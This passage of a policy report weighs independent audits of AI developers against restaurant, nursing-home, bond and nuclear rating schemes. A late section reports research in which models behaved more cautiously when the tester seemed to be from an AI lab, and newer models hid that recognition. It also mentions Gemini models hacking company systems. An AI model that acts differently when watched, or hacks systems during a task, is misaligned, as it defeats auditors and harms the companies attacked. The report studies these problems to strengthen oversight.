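| Ohio HB 628 | Voluntary system of verifiers | Heard in a House committee |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Compulsory licensed verifiers for the very largest developers | Introduced in July 2026, in committee |

Fathom has promoted most of the state bills, and its announcements can make them sound more advanced than they are. Fathom (2026) called Virginia's bill landmark legislation when the governor signed it, but the law only requires a commission to evaluate the idea. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced in January, would have written verifiers into state law. Connecticut went further by approving a pilot in which verifiers would assess whether AI products meet the state's safety standards, according to Fathom.

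The federal proposals are much closer to Hadfield and Clark's original idea, because they would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would also have required a verifier that found an imminent threat to notify the attorneys general of the US and participating states, who could then ask a court to intervene. California's SB 813 does not require a verifier to report such a threat to anyone except its client.

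## Restaurants, nursing homes, bonds and nuclear plants: what ratings change

Published grades for AI developers, such as the AI Safety Index, are too new to show whether they change what companies do. Four older rating systems offer more evidence. Los Angeles County grades restaurant kitchens, Medicare gives nursing homes stars, private agencies rate bonds, and an industry institute confidentially grades American nuclear plants. In all four, a business can respond to a grade by doing better work or by finding a way to get a better grade for the same work.

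### Hygiene cards in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but restaurants did not have to show customers the results. A month after the broadcast, the county voted to make restaurants display the result of their latest hygiene inspection, and inspectors began issuing cards on January 16, 1998. They deducted a set number of points from 100 for each fault, such as 5 for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for signs of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C.

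In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) treated the sudden change as a natural experiment. They obtained the results of every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, quarterly sales figures for 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions data for California from 1995 to 1999. Inspectors visited at random times, and each of the county's 88 cities decided when to make the cards compulsory, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had cards with those that did not yet.

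Where display was compulsory, average scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, after the researchers allowed for changes in the scoring rules. The cards gave restaurants a financial reason to improve. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene did not affect its revenue. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

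Some of the improvement in scores came from lenient grading rather than cleaner kitchens. Scores had been spread smoothly before the cards, but afterwards many restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think inspectors were overlooking a fault to spare restaurants that would otherwise have got 89. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, so the card gave diners less help in choosing between them.

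### Did fewer people fall ill?

Hospital records were the best evidence that kitchens had really become cleaner. In 1998 admissions for food-borne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Jin and Leslie also checked admissions for digestive disorders that food does not cause, to rule out a general change in hospital admissions. They estimated that the cards had cut food-borne admissions by about 20%.

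This estimate was influential. Nearly 30 places, including New York City and the United Kingdom, later adopted restaurant grading. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the estimate in 61% of the debates they identified. Ho and colleagues were the first to recheck it. They did so after realising, while planning a trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, that hospital admissions there varied too much to reveal even a 20% effect.

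A longer run of hospital data, covering 1983 to 2009, and laboratory reports of salmonella going back to 1964 revealed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state a few years before Los Angeles introduced restaurant grade cards. The main cause seems to have been contamination at a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, and infections fell across the region. The salmonella rate fell as far in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, as it did in Los Angeles.

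| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (cards begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied the original model to the rest of Southern California, as if its counties had introduced cards in 1998, and found almost the same "effect". The model also assumed that food-borne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but in fact one was falling and the other rising. When they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the effect disappeared. In a comparison with the whole state, a smaller effect remained until they included campylobacter, another very common food-borne infection.

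Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, stood by their conclusion. They found a pronounced fall in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but no significant fall relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too, which is possible, since a restaurant chain might clean up all its kitchens. But safer eggs are a much better explanation, because infections in Orange County began to fall two years before the cards, and in 1998 they fell twice as fast there as in Los Angeles.

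Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The cards therefore probably changed where people ate and how hard restaurants worked for an A, but there is no good evidence that they prevented illness.

How a grade is displayed also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst restaurants cut them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive a second one.

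### How Medicare awards stars to nursing homes

Leslie himself doubted that the lesson of the restaurants would apply everywhere. He warned that health insurers might change their behaviour to suit the grading criteria even if the criteria were poor, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). Something similar happened with nursing homes. CMS has given each home between one and five stars since December 2008. CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) sets out the calculation:

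1. Start with the home's rating from health inspections, between one and five stars.
2. Add a star if its staffing rating is five stars, or subtract one if its staffing rating is one star.
3. Do the same for its rating on quality measures, such as the share of residents who have had a serious fall.

The total cannot go below one star or above five, and a home with one star for inspections can gain only one more.

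State inspectors visit nursing homes unannounced, about once a year, and stay for several days. A single fault that could cause more than minimal harm adds 4 penalty points, and a widespread, immediate danger to residents adds at least 150. Federal inspectors accompany or repeat 5% of the visits to check the states' work. Since July 2025, the latest inspection and the past year's complaints have counted for 75% of the score and older findings for the rest, according to CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025).

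CMS then ranks homes within each state. The worst 20% get one star for inspections and the middle 70% get two, three or four, according to its *Five Star State Level Cut Point Tables* (2026). So a three-star home in a state with poor care could be worse than a two-star home elsewhere.

The formula gives the most weight to the inspectors' rating, but Han, Yaraghi and Gopal point out in *Five star ratings for sub par service* that the other two ratings could raise an average home with three stars from its inspectors to five overall. For years both of those ratings depended largely on what homes reported about themselves, and the paper gives strong evidence that homes inflated these figures.

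### The falls that homes left out

CMS has largely fixed the problem with staffing data. Homes used to report their staffing levels around the time of an inspection, when they had an incentive to schedule extra staff. Since April 2018 the stars have used payroll records, which cover every day. These showed that many homes had fewer staff than their earlier reports had suggested, as LeadingAge New York, a nursing home trade association, acknowledged. That July, CMS gave 1,387 of 15,616 homes its lowest staffing rating, mostly because they had gone without a registered nurse on too many days or had not supplied records to prove otherwise, according to KFF Health News' *Neglect Unchecked*. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) describes an analysis of the payroll data, which found that staffing varied widely from day to day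 and was thin at weekends.

Many of the quality measures still rely on what the homes report. When a resident breaks a hip in a fall, the home must record the injury, and CMS uses these records to calculate the home's fall rate. But if the resident goes to hospital, the hospital also sends Medicare a bill. Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, matched these bills with the homes' records at 13,179 nursing homes from 2011 to 2017. The homes had reported only 60.0% of 98,669 falls that put a resident in hospital with a major injury, and 67.7% of 39,894 serious pressure ulcers.

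Nursing homes that reported fewer than half of their falls averaged 3.69 stars for quality, slightly more than the 3.52 averaged by homes that reported over 80%. But they did worse on inspections (2.69 stars against 2.84) and staffing, and their overall rating was slightly lower. The weight of inspections in the formula therefore kept underreporting from raising the overall rating.

*Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found the same problem in newer data. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report the falls it examined. The Washington Times (2025) described a five-star home that published a fall rate of 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%, after reporting only three of its serious falls. A family that picked the home with the lowest fall rate might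 have picked the one with the worst reporting. Some of these omissions are probably careless rather than dishonest, but either kind can improve a home's rating.

CMS agreed with the inspector general's two recommendations, to make the data on falls more accurate and to consider similar fixes to other measures. The inspector general still lists both as unimplemented. CMS has done more about antipsychotic drugs, which some homes use to sedate residents. The measure of antipsychotic use leaves out residents with schizophrenia, so a home could improve its score by falsely recording that diagnosis. In 2023 CMS began to audit these diagnoses, and it cuts a home's quality rating to one star for six months if the audit finds errors. It also designed a new measure, due in January 2026, that adds insurance claims to the homes' own records. Adding the claims raised the share of long-stay residents known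 to be receiving the drugs from 14.64% to 16.98%, partly because the claims cover a longer period.

Honest homes can also lose stars when others exaggerate their results. Every six months, CMS raises the score needed for each quality rating by half of the average recent improvement, according to the trade association LeadingAge. Without these increases, nearly every home could eventually reach five stars. But if scores rise because other homes have stopped reporting falls, an honest home needs a higher score to keep its stars.

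Little evidence suggests that star ratings strongly affect which nursing home people choose. Ho and colleagues cite research by Werner and others which found that nursing-home report cards led patients to choose better-rated homes, but the effect was minimal. Families often have to choose quickly, and may care more about being able to visit. CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System* advises them that a nearby home may be better than a higher-rated one far away.

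### Bond ratings paid for by the issuer

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell, and a rating agency grades how likely the borrower is to repay it. The safest bonds get a triple-A rating. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the largest agencies began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds.

Moody's was already charging companies for rating their bonds when Standard & Poor's (S&P) started to do so in 1974, which gave researchers an unusually clean comparison. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors still paid S&P. After S&P began charging companies, its ratings rose to match Moody's, mainly for bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit.

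The conflict of interest became much more dangerous with mortgage securities. An investment bank would pool thousands of home loans and divide the repayments into layers. The bottom layer took the first losses, so the top layers could get a triple-A rating even if many borrowers were risky. The larger the triple-A layer, the more the bank earned. The bank could show its plan to several agencies, ask each how large a layer it would approve, and hire the most generous. A few banks brought the agencies most of this business, so a strict agency risked losing a large share of it.

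*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined how a leading agency rated 916 complex securities, many of them built from mortgage bonds. The agency often approved a larger triple-A layer than its own model supported, and securities that received bigger upward adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave triple-A ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

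Fees were only part of the problem. The agencies' models relied on data from years in which house prices had mostly risen, and underestimated the risk that mortgages across the country would default together. The agencies also did little to check the information that lenders supplied about borrowers. Government rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds and restricted some funds to buying them, so many investors needed high ratings whether or not they believed them.

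*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied how corporate bond ratings changed as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. Competition encourages accuracy when a rater's customers want it, but these agencies' customers were bond issuers, who want high grades.

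### What changed after 2008

In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created an office in the SEC to examine every registered rating agency each year. It also required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, so that fewer investors would have to rely on them. Under SEC rules, agencies must publish their track records and keep sales staff away from rating decisions, and they may not advise an issuer on how to design a security that they will rate. An issuer that hires an agency to rate a mortgage security must also give other agencies access to the same data, so that they can publish unsolicited ratings. The European Union went further in 2013 by requiring two ratings for such securities and making issuers change agencies periodically for the most complex ones.

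However, issuers still choose and pay their agencies. The US Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new security of this kind, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned pollution auditors. But the final law required only a study of the idea, and the SEC has not adopted it. Lawsuits have made careless ratings more expensive for agencies, though the payments came years after the ratings failed. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's almost $864 million in 2017 to settle government claims.

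### Confidential grades for nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) takes its title from their motive, which was that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Federal law also makes every operator contribute if the damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's insurance.

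About every two years, INPO sends a team of roughly 20 people to each plant for about two weeks. Some work for INPO and others are on loan from plants run by other companies. They watch crews in the control room, follow maintenance work, read records and interview staff. They judge the plant against INPO's own standards, which go beyond the legal minimum, and INPO grades it from 1 (the best) to 5.

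The team reports to the company's chief executive as well as the plant's managers. Rees describes a yearly meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how every plant had done. An executive whose plant had a poor grade therefore had to face the people whose business it endangered. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also takes the grade into account when setting premiums.

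INPO does not publish its grades or plant reports. It argues that staff will talk more openly about mistakes if their words cannot end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withhold reports on plant incidents that INPO had given it voluntarily, partly because INPO might otherwise stop sharing them. But this secrecy means that people who live near a plant cannot see its grade or judge whether INPO has been too lenient.

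INPO works alongside the NRC, which licenses plants, keeps its own inspectors at each site, publishes its own colour-coded assessments, and can fine an operator or shut a reactor down. NRC staff can read INPO's evaluations, and the commission generally accepts training programmes that INPO's academy has accredited instead of assessing each one from scratch.

Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows how much INPO can depend on the regulator. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without lasting improvement. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. In early 1988 INPO's president sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO knew about the problems and had access to the directors, but its criticism became much harder to ignore after the government shut the plant.

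### Are the plants safer?

American plants have become much more reliable since INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical reactor shut down automatically several times a year, and by the 2000s the average was less than once a year. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. No American plant has had another accident as serious as Three Mile Island.

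INPO's effect is hard to isolate because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, operators improved their training and control rooms, and engineers learned from experience. Every company joined INPO, so researchers have no plants outside the system for comparison. Ownership may also matter. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that some safety measures improved after utilities sold plants to independent companies, which lose revenue whenever a reactor stops. INPO graded the plants before and after the sales.

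INPO can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held back the high-pressure cooling water. The damage had developed over several years, and neither INPO's teams nor the government's resident inspectors had stopped it.

### Why some grades worked better than others

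| | Who uses the grade | Who measures | What a bad grade costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | Diners | County inspectors | Revenue, with an A worth about 5% more than a B |
| Nursing homes | Residents and their families | State inspectors, payroll records and the homes themselves | Some residents, though probably few |
| Bonds | Investors, and for years government rules | Agencies, mainly using the issuer's data | Higher borrowing costs, unless another agency is kinder |
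| Nuclear plants | Chief executives, boards and an insurer | INPO staff and employees of other operators | Higher premiums and pressure from peers |

A valuable grade gives a business more reason to improve, but also to manipulate the grade. Banks had more to gain from a triple-A rating than any restaurant had from an A, and they could choose who awarded it. Restaurants could not choose their inspectors, so the clearest distortion was in scores near the boundary between grades, which were off by a point or two. Making a grade matter more is therefore risky unless someone also protects the underlying measurements from manipulation.

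Few people see a nuclear plant's grade, but those who do can order repairs, replace managers or raise the plant's insurance premium, and they know enough to ask about the reasons for the grade, whereas a diner who sees a restaurant's grade can only eat somewhere else. A confidential grade may therefore influence conduct more than a public one, but only if executives care about the result. Nuclear operators share the cost of each other's accidents, while a restaurant may gain customers when its neighbour fails an inspection.

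Using outside inspectors for everything would be expensive, and no inspector can watch a nursing home every night. CMS made its best corrections with payroll records and insurance claims, which were created for purposes other than awarding stars. For example, a home that doesn't report a fall cannot easily remove it from the hospital's bill.

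## Which features would work for AI developers

All eight older regimes give a government body power over the checkers, the inspected businesses or both, but several of the AI regimes have no government body with either power. The table leaves out bills that have not passed.

| Regime | Writes the standard | Approves the checker | Checks | Publishes | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit law | Each developer, on topics the state lists | Nobody | Auditor the developer hires | The developer, with redactions | State attorney general |
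| White House accord | The companies | Nobody | Auditor or evaluator the company hires | Nobody has to | Nobody |
| California SB 813 | Not yet settled | A state agency | Verifier, if the developer wants one | Nobody has to | The agency, which can remove verifiers |
| EU code of practice | European Commission | Nobody | Evaluators the developer hires | The developer, mainly to regulators | AI Office |
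| EU platform audits | EU law, with gaps that platforms fill | Nobody | Auditor the platform hires | The platform | European Commission |
| METR's reviews | No fixed standard | Nobody | METR, by invitation | METR, within limits the developer sets | Nobody |
| British and American testing institutes | The institutes | Not needed | Government staff | The institutes, selectively | Nobody directly |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | The same institute | Volunteer experts | The same institute | Nobody |
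| US company accounts | Accounting bodies and the PCAOB | PCAOB | Audit firm the company hires | The company | SEC and PCAOB |
| Gujarat experiment | Government | State regulator | Auditor assigned at random | Nobody | State regulator |
| Hospitals | CMS and accreditors | CMS | Accreditor the hospital hires, or the state | The accreditor, mainly the verdict | CMS |
| Colleges | Accreditors | Education Department | Accreditor | The accreditor, mainly the verdict | Education Department and states |
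| Restaurants | County | Not needed | County inspectors | The restaurant, on a card | Customers and the county |
| Nursing homes | CMS | CMS | State inspectors, and the homes themselves | CMS | CMS and states |
| Bonds | Each rating agency | SEC | Agency the issuer hires | The agency | Investors |
| Nuclear plants | INPO and the NRC | Not needed | INPO teams and NRC inspectors | The NRC, while INPO's grades stay secret | NRC |

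### Dividing the work

The federal government is well suited to approve and supervise auditors. The same few developers sell their models in every state, and auditors should not need separate approval in each. Federal agencies also hold the classified knowledge needed to judge some tests involving weapons and cyberattacks. They could set a minimum standard for safety frameworks, so that a developer could no longer pass an audit by promising very little.

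States can act before Congress does, and their attorneys general can bring cases if federal officials lose interest. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's experience will give federal lawmakers evidence to use. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, in September. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether developers should have to accept embedded evaluators and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

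Independent bodies are best suited to checking AI developers, designing test methods and publishing ratings. They should not judge their own independence, though the first version of SB 813 would have let them.

### Paying auditors separately

In Gujarat, auditors became much more honest after researchers changed how they were chosen, paid and rechecked. AI auditing has a similar payment problem. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small organisations that can easily come to depend on the companies they assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a central body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

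A levy on developers could pay for this. If a fairly thorough audit cost $2 million, auditing six developers would cost $12 million a year. An equal share would be at most 0.4% of revenue for any company large enough to fall under the Illinois law.

But developers can influence an auditor without paying for the audit. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator called Andy who is assessing his sister's AI company. During the assessment, she offers him a job at four times his salary, with shares. He also worries that the company won't invite him back if his report is critical, so he writes a favourable one. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, would miss much of this. Its employment check overlooks pending job offers, recent jobs and past consulting, and the standard cannot stop a developer from using future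 access to pressure evaluators.

The body that pays auditors should therefore also assign them to developers for a fixed term, and the law should give them access that a developer cannot withdraw. Banning developers from offering auditors jobs during an audit and for a year afterwards would address cases like that of Andy's sister, though it would put off some specialists who hope to work for a developer later. Fear of losing access does not always silence reviewers. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reports and has since received more access, though another developer might be less tolerant.

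### Repeating and supervising auditors' work

Some rechecks would be easier in AI than they were in Gujarat. The smoke an auditor measured is gone by the time an engineer returns, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, and a second team could run the same test on it with the same settings. The model's answers vary from run to run, so the team would need to repeat the test many times and compare the results statistically.

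A second team can repeat an auditor's tests only if the developer keeps the model, its safety settings and the raw logs. *Independent evaluations*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes a commenter who argues that companies should assess themselves against clear criteria, partly to leave records for outside auditors. Repeating a test would expose invented or misread results but not a bad choice of test, so the second team should also run some tests of its own. Government testing institutes could do both, because they do not compete with private auditors for clients.

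The small number of developers makes supervision easier too. The PCAOB reviewed 256 audits at the four largest accounting firms in 2025, only a fraction of their work. A supervisor with six frontier audits a year could read every file. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, insurers and philanthropists pay for public analysis of how good the audits are, which would need no new law.

The supervisor would have to recruit from a very small field, in which people move between policy research, AI developers and government. Since working on the Carnegie report on SB 53, one writer has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. These moves are legitimate and spread expertise, but a supervisor would need cooling-off rules and some staff from other fields, such as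 accident investigators.

### Opening up secrets safely

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under strict terms. AI auditors could use similar methods, such as letting only part of the team read the most sensitive files, on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share, though the summary would be much less convincing if the developer's own model wrote it.

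Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. But he shares the concern that evaluators based inside a company will find it hard to criticise people they have befriended there.

Audits should protect confidential information from thieves and rivals, but regulators should still see the findings. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that confidentiality agreements between developers and assessors should never block a regulator's access. OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, provided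 that it has a limit and a regulator learns of the flaw immediately.

Rules on redaction are harder to settle. Amodei has proposed letting Anthropic redact sensitive or proprietary information from embedded evaluators' findings, but not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". An official who could read both the redacted and unredacted versions could at least tell whether a developer had followed Amodei's rule.

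### Protecting people who report problems

An employee may be the only person who can tell an auditor that a test is missing from the logs. Employees should therefore be able to speak privately to auditors and regulators without risking their jobs. The same protection should cover contractors and the auditor's own staff. When a specialist at Arthur Andersen objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained and he was taken off the account.

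The evidence for protecting people who report problems is weaker than for rechecks, because it consists of reasoning and individual cases rather than measured effects. But protection costs little, and a mistaken report does limited harm if an auditor investigates before anyone acts on it. Job protection alone may not persuade someone to report a problem if their shares in the developer are worth millions. Rewards could help, though they might tempt people to wait until a problem is serious enough to earn one.

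### Standards that are still missing

AI auditors have no limit for catastrophic risk comparable to the legal limit on smoke that Gujarat's auditors could measure against. The vocabulary is also unsettled. Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI*, a Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) report, that people use "auditing", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably.

Work on standards for outside evaluators has started. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent they should be, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Johnson reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators.

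Audits can begin before regulators have solved the whole problem. Regulators could already require a developer to disclose every run of a dangerous-capability test, keep the logs and name the person who approved a release. Auditors would usually agree on whether the developer had done these things. They would agree much less often on whether a safeguard was strong enough, so in early audits they should explain that judgement instead of giving a simple pass or fail.

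### A yearly audit and a year of releases

An AI developer's models change while an auditor examines them, unlike last year's financial accounts. For example, according to its announcements, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, on November 9.

Suppose an auditor examined calendar year 2026 and delivered the report on March 31, 2027, and Anthropic took the full 30 days Illinois allows to publish it.

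| Model | Launch | Time from launch to publication on April 30, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About a year |
| Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 325 days |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | 172 days |

The report would be too late to influence any of the three launches. Working faster would not help much, since a report published on December 31 would also be too late for all three. A report published on June 30 would be too late for the first two and could include little about the third. The count leaves out other models Anthropic released in 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

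Fable 5.2 came out only 153 days after Fable 5, so a slow audit might describe a model that most customers have stopped using. METR's eleven-week review of Anthropic's research ended on October 29, eleven days before Fable 5.2's release. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its software can make some findings misleading "within days or weeks".

They would therefore use periodic audits only for slow-changing matters, such as governance, and review major releases separately. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) similarly argues for continuing evaluation instead of occasional tests. A review can influence a launch only if it happens beforehand. A developer under pressure from rivals will want the review to be short, so someone else should set its minimum length.

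### Models that react to the tester

The engineers in Gujarat got honest readings partly because they arrived unannounced. Unannounced tests are harder to arrange for an AI model, which may detect who is testing it. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported an experiment in which researchers gave models the same tasks but changed the identity of the person asking. According to Krywko, the average effects were small. But when the person seemed to work for an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their written reasoning was longer and more critical.

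Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer models no longer do this visibly, which makes the behaviour harder to detect. An auditor could read every transcript of a test and find no sign of unusual behaviour.

Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when nothing suggests that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling does not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both sampling and testing. Records of ordinary use would show whether a model behaves as it did in tests, and auditors would use the tests to look for dangers that no customer has yet met. Those records contain private conversations, so auditors would need to remove names or let software do most of the reading.

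### Few clients and few auditors

Some other professions limit the share of a firm's fees that can come from one client to 15%. A firm whose clients all pay the same amount needs at least seven clients to stay within that limit. If there were only six frontier developers, a firm that specialized in auditing them would break the limit even if it audited all six.

A large accounting firm could meet it easily because most of its income comes from other work, but the firm would need to borrow or hire the technical staff. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every kind of role on the development team because it can't audit a role without one, but few firms could assemble such a team.

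Separate payment would solve part of this problem, because a firm that is assigned its clients loses nothing by offending one. The shortage of staff would remain, which is a good reason to concentrate the most thorough audits on the few most capable developers. Desai also warns against making assurance so expensive that smaller developers cannot take part.

### Why a safe record proves little

Sales figures showed whether diners cared about restaurant grades, and hospital bills showed which nursing homes hid residents' falls. Catastrophes should be very rare, so they are much harder to use as a test of AI developers' ratings.

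Suppose that six developers operate for five years without causing a catastrophe, for a total of 30 safe developer-years. If each had a 9.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the probability of this clean record would be 0.905^30, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out only rates above roughly 10% a year. At a rate just below that, six developers would cause a catastrophe about every 20 months on average. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 safe developer-years, or 50 years for six developers.

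The calculation assumes that every developer has the same risk every year, that their risks are independent, and that everyone would notice a catastrophe and know who caused it. But models are becoming more capable, so past years are weaker evidence about future ones. Developers also use similar methods and may share weaknesses, so six companies provide less evidence than six independent trials would.

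Comparing the records of developers with different grades would provide even less evidence of whether the grades are accurate. If three developers with an A each had a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and three with a D each had a 5% chance, the grades would correctly separate companies whose risks differ tenfold. But there would be a 43% chance that neither group caused a catastrophe in five years, in which case their records would look identical.

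Smaller incidents are more common and could provide an earlier test. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists several from the summer and autumn of 2026. The main difficulty is that companies may disclose incidents months after they happen. On September 18, Google announced that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. The AI Safety Index had stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so its reviewers could not have taken the hacks into account.

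Counting incidents can also penalize honest developers, because those that search their logs carefully will find more. Nursing homes had a similar problem until researchers compared the homes' reports with hospital bills. Reports from hacked companies and from the firms that host AI systems could provide the same check on AI developers' own reports, since developers cannot delete them.

### What happens after a bad report

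Even an accurate audit may not change how a company behaves. Miranda Bogen, who founded CDT's AI Governance Lab and used to work on responsible AI at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (*CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). She points to the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation.

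CDT has set out eight conditions for effective assessment. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Existing schemes and proposals show all three dangers. Auditors in Illinois don't have to judge whether a framework is strong enough. Most industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risk, which may leave out harms to civil rights. The first version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a strong defence against claims by injured people.

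New York City's law on AI hiring tools shows the risk of leaving it unclear who must be audited. Since July 2023, employers that use certain tools have had to get a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used a tool it covers, but outsiders could not tell. CDT also thinks the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Illinois has partly avoided these problems by setting computing power and revenue thresholds for covered developers and publishing a list of them.

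An audit law should also say what happens when auditors find a serious problem. For example, it could give the developer 30 days to fix the problem or explain to a regulator why it disagrees with the finding, and let the regulator restrict the model if the fix or explanation is inadequate.

### Government inspectors or private auditors?

The best argument for direct government inspection is that inspectors don't depend on the companies they inspect for business and don't need their consent. Restaurants in Los Angeles could not choose a lenient inspector, and the NRC could close Peach Bottom after years of private criticism from INPO had achieved little. Government inspectors can compel a company to answer questions and can pass evidence directly to the people who impose penalties. Medicare patients did no worse in hospitals that states inspected than in those that private accreditors approved.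 Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can hire the necessary experts.

There is also a strong case for private auditors. They can pay more, hire faster and work in several countries, and one firm's error or a cut to one agency's budget need not affect every audit. They also keep a government from being the only judge of companies that it buys from or dislikes. The White House has already used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market.

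Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* supports private verifiers by citing company accounts, where shared standards, certification and clear liability let investors check what companies told them. The example is fair, but it supports public supervision equally well, since Congress had to create the PCAOB to oversee auditors after Enron.

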